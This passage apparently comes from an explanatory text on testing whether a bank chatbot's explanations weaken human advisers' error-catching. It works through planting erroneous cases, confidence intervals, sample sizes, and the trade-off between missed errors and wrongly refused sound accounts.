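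2. Software mixes these cases into the advisers' ordinary work, and randomly decides which ones include the chatbot's explanation.
3. If an adviser approves a planted case, the software stops it before an account opens and tells the adviser what they missed.
4. The bank compares how many errors advisers catch with and without the explanation.

Advisers should know in advance that planted cases exist, and that the bank is testing the procedure rather than looking for someone to punish.

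Suppose the bank plants 20 errors in each condition. Advisers catch 17 (85%) without the explanation and 12 (60%) with it, a gap of 25 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 20 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 20), or about −2 to 52 points. The explanation might make no difference, or it might reduce the share of errors advisers catch by about 50 points.

With 80 errors in each condition and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 12 to 38 points, which is good evidence that the explanation does harm. If ten advisers each review 40 summaries a day and one in 40 is planted, the bank will need 16 working days to collect all 160 results. Planting errors more often would be quicker but would also make advisers more alert than usual. The interval calculation treats each result as independent, so the true interval will be wider if a few careless advisers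 account for most of the misses.

The bank also has to count the sound accounts that advisers refuse, because someone who refused everything would catch every error. Suppose advisers wrongly refuse 7 of 20 sound accounts without the explanation and 2 of 20 with it. They would then decide 30 of the 40 accounts correctly with or without it. The explanation would have made them more willing to approve accounts, but no worse overall at telling sound accounts from bad ones.

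The better condition depends on how common real errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one summary in 40 is wrong, 400 summaries contain 10 errors. Hiding the explanation would help advisers catch two or three more of them, but would also lead them to refuse about 98 more sound accounts. That is 39 unnecessary refusals for each additional error caught. The bank might accept this if a refusal only means a phone call to ask Tom about his car, but not if it means turning him away.
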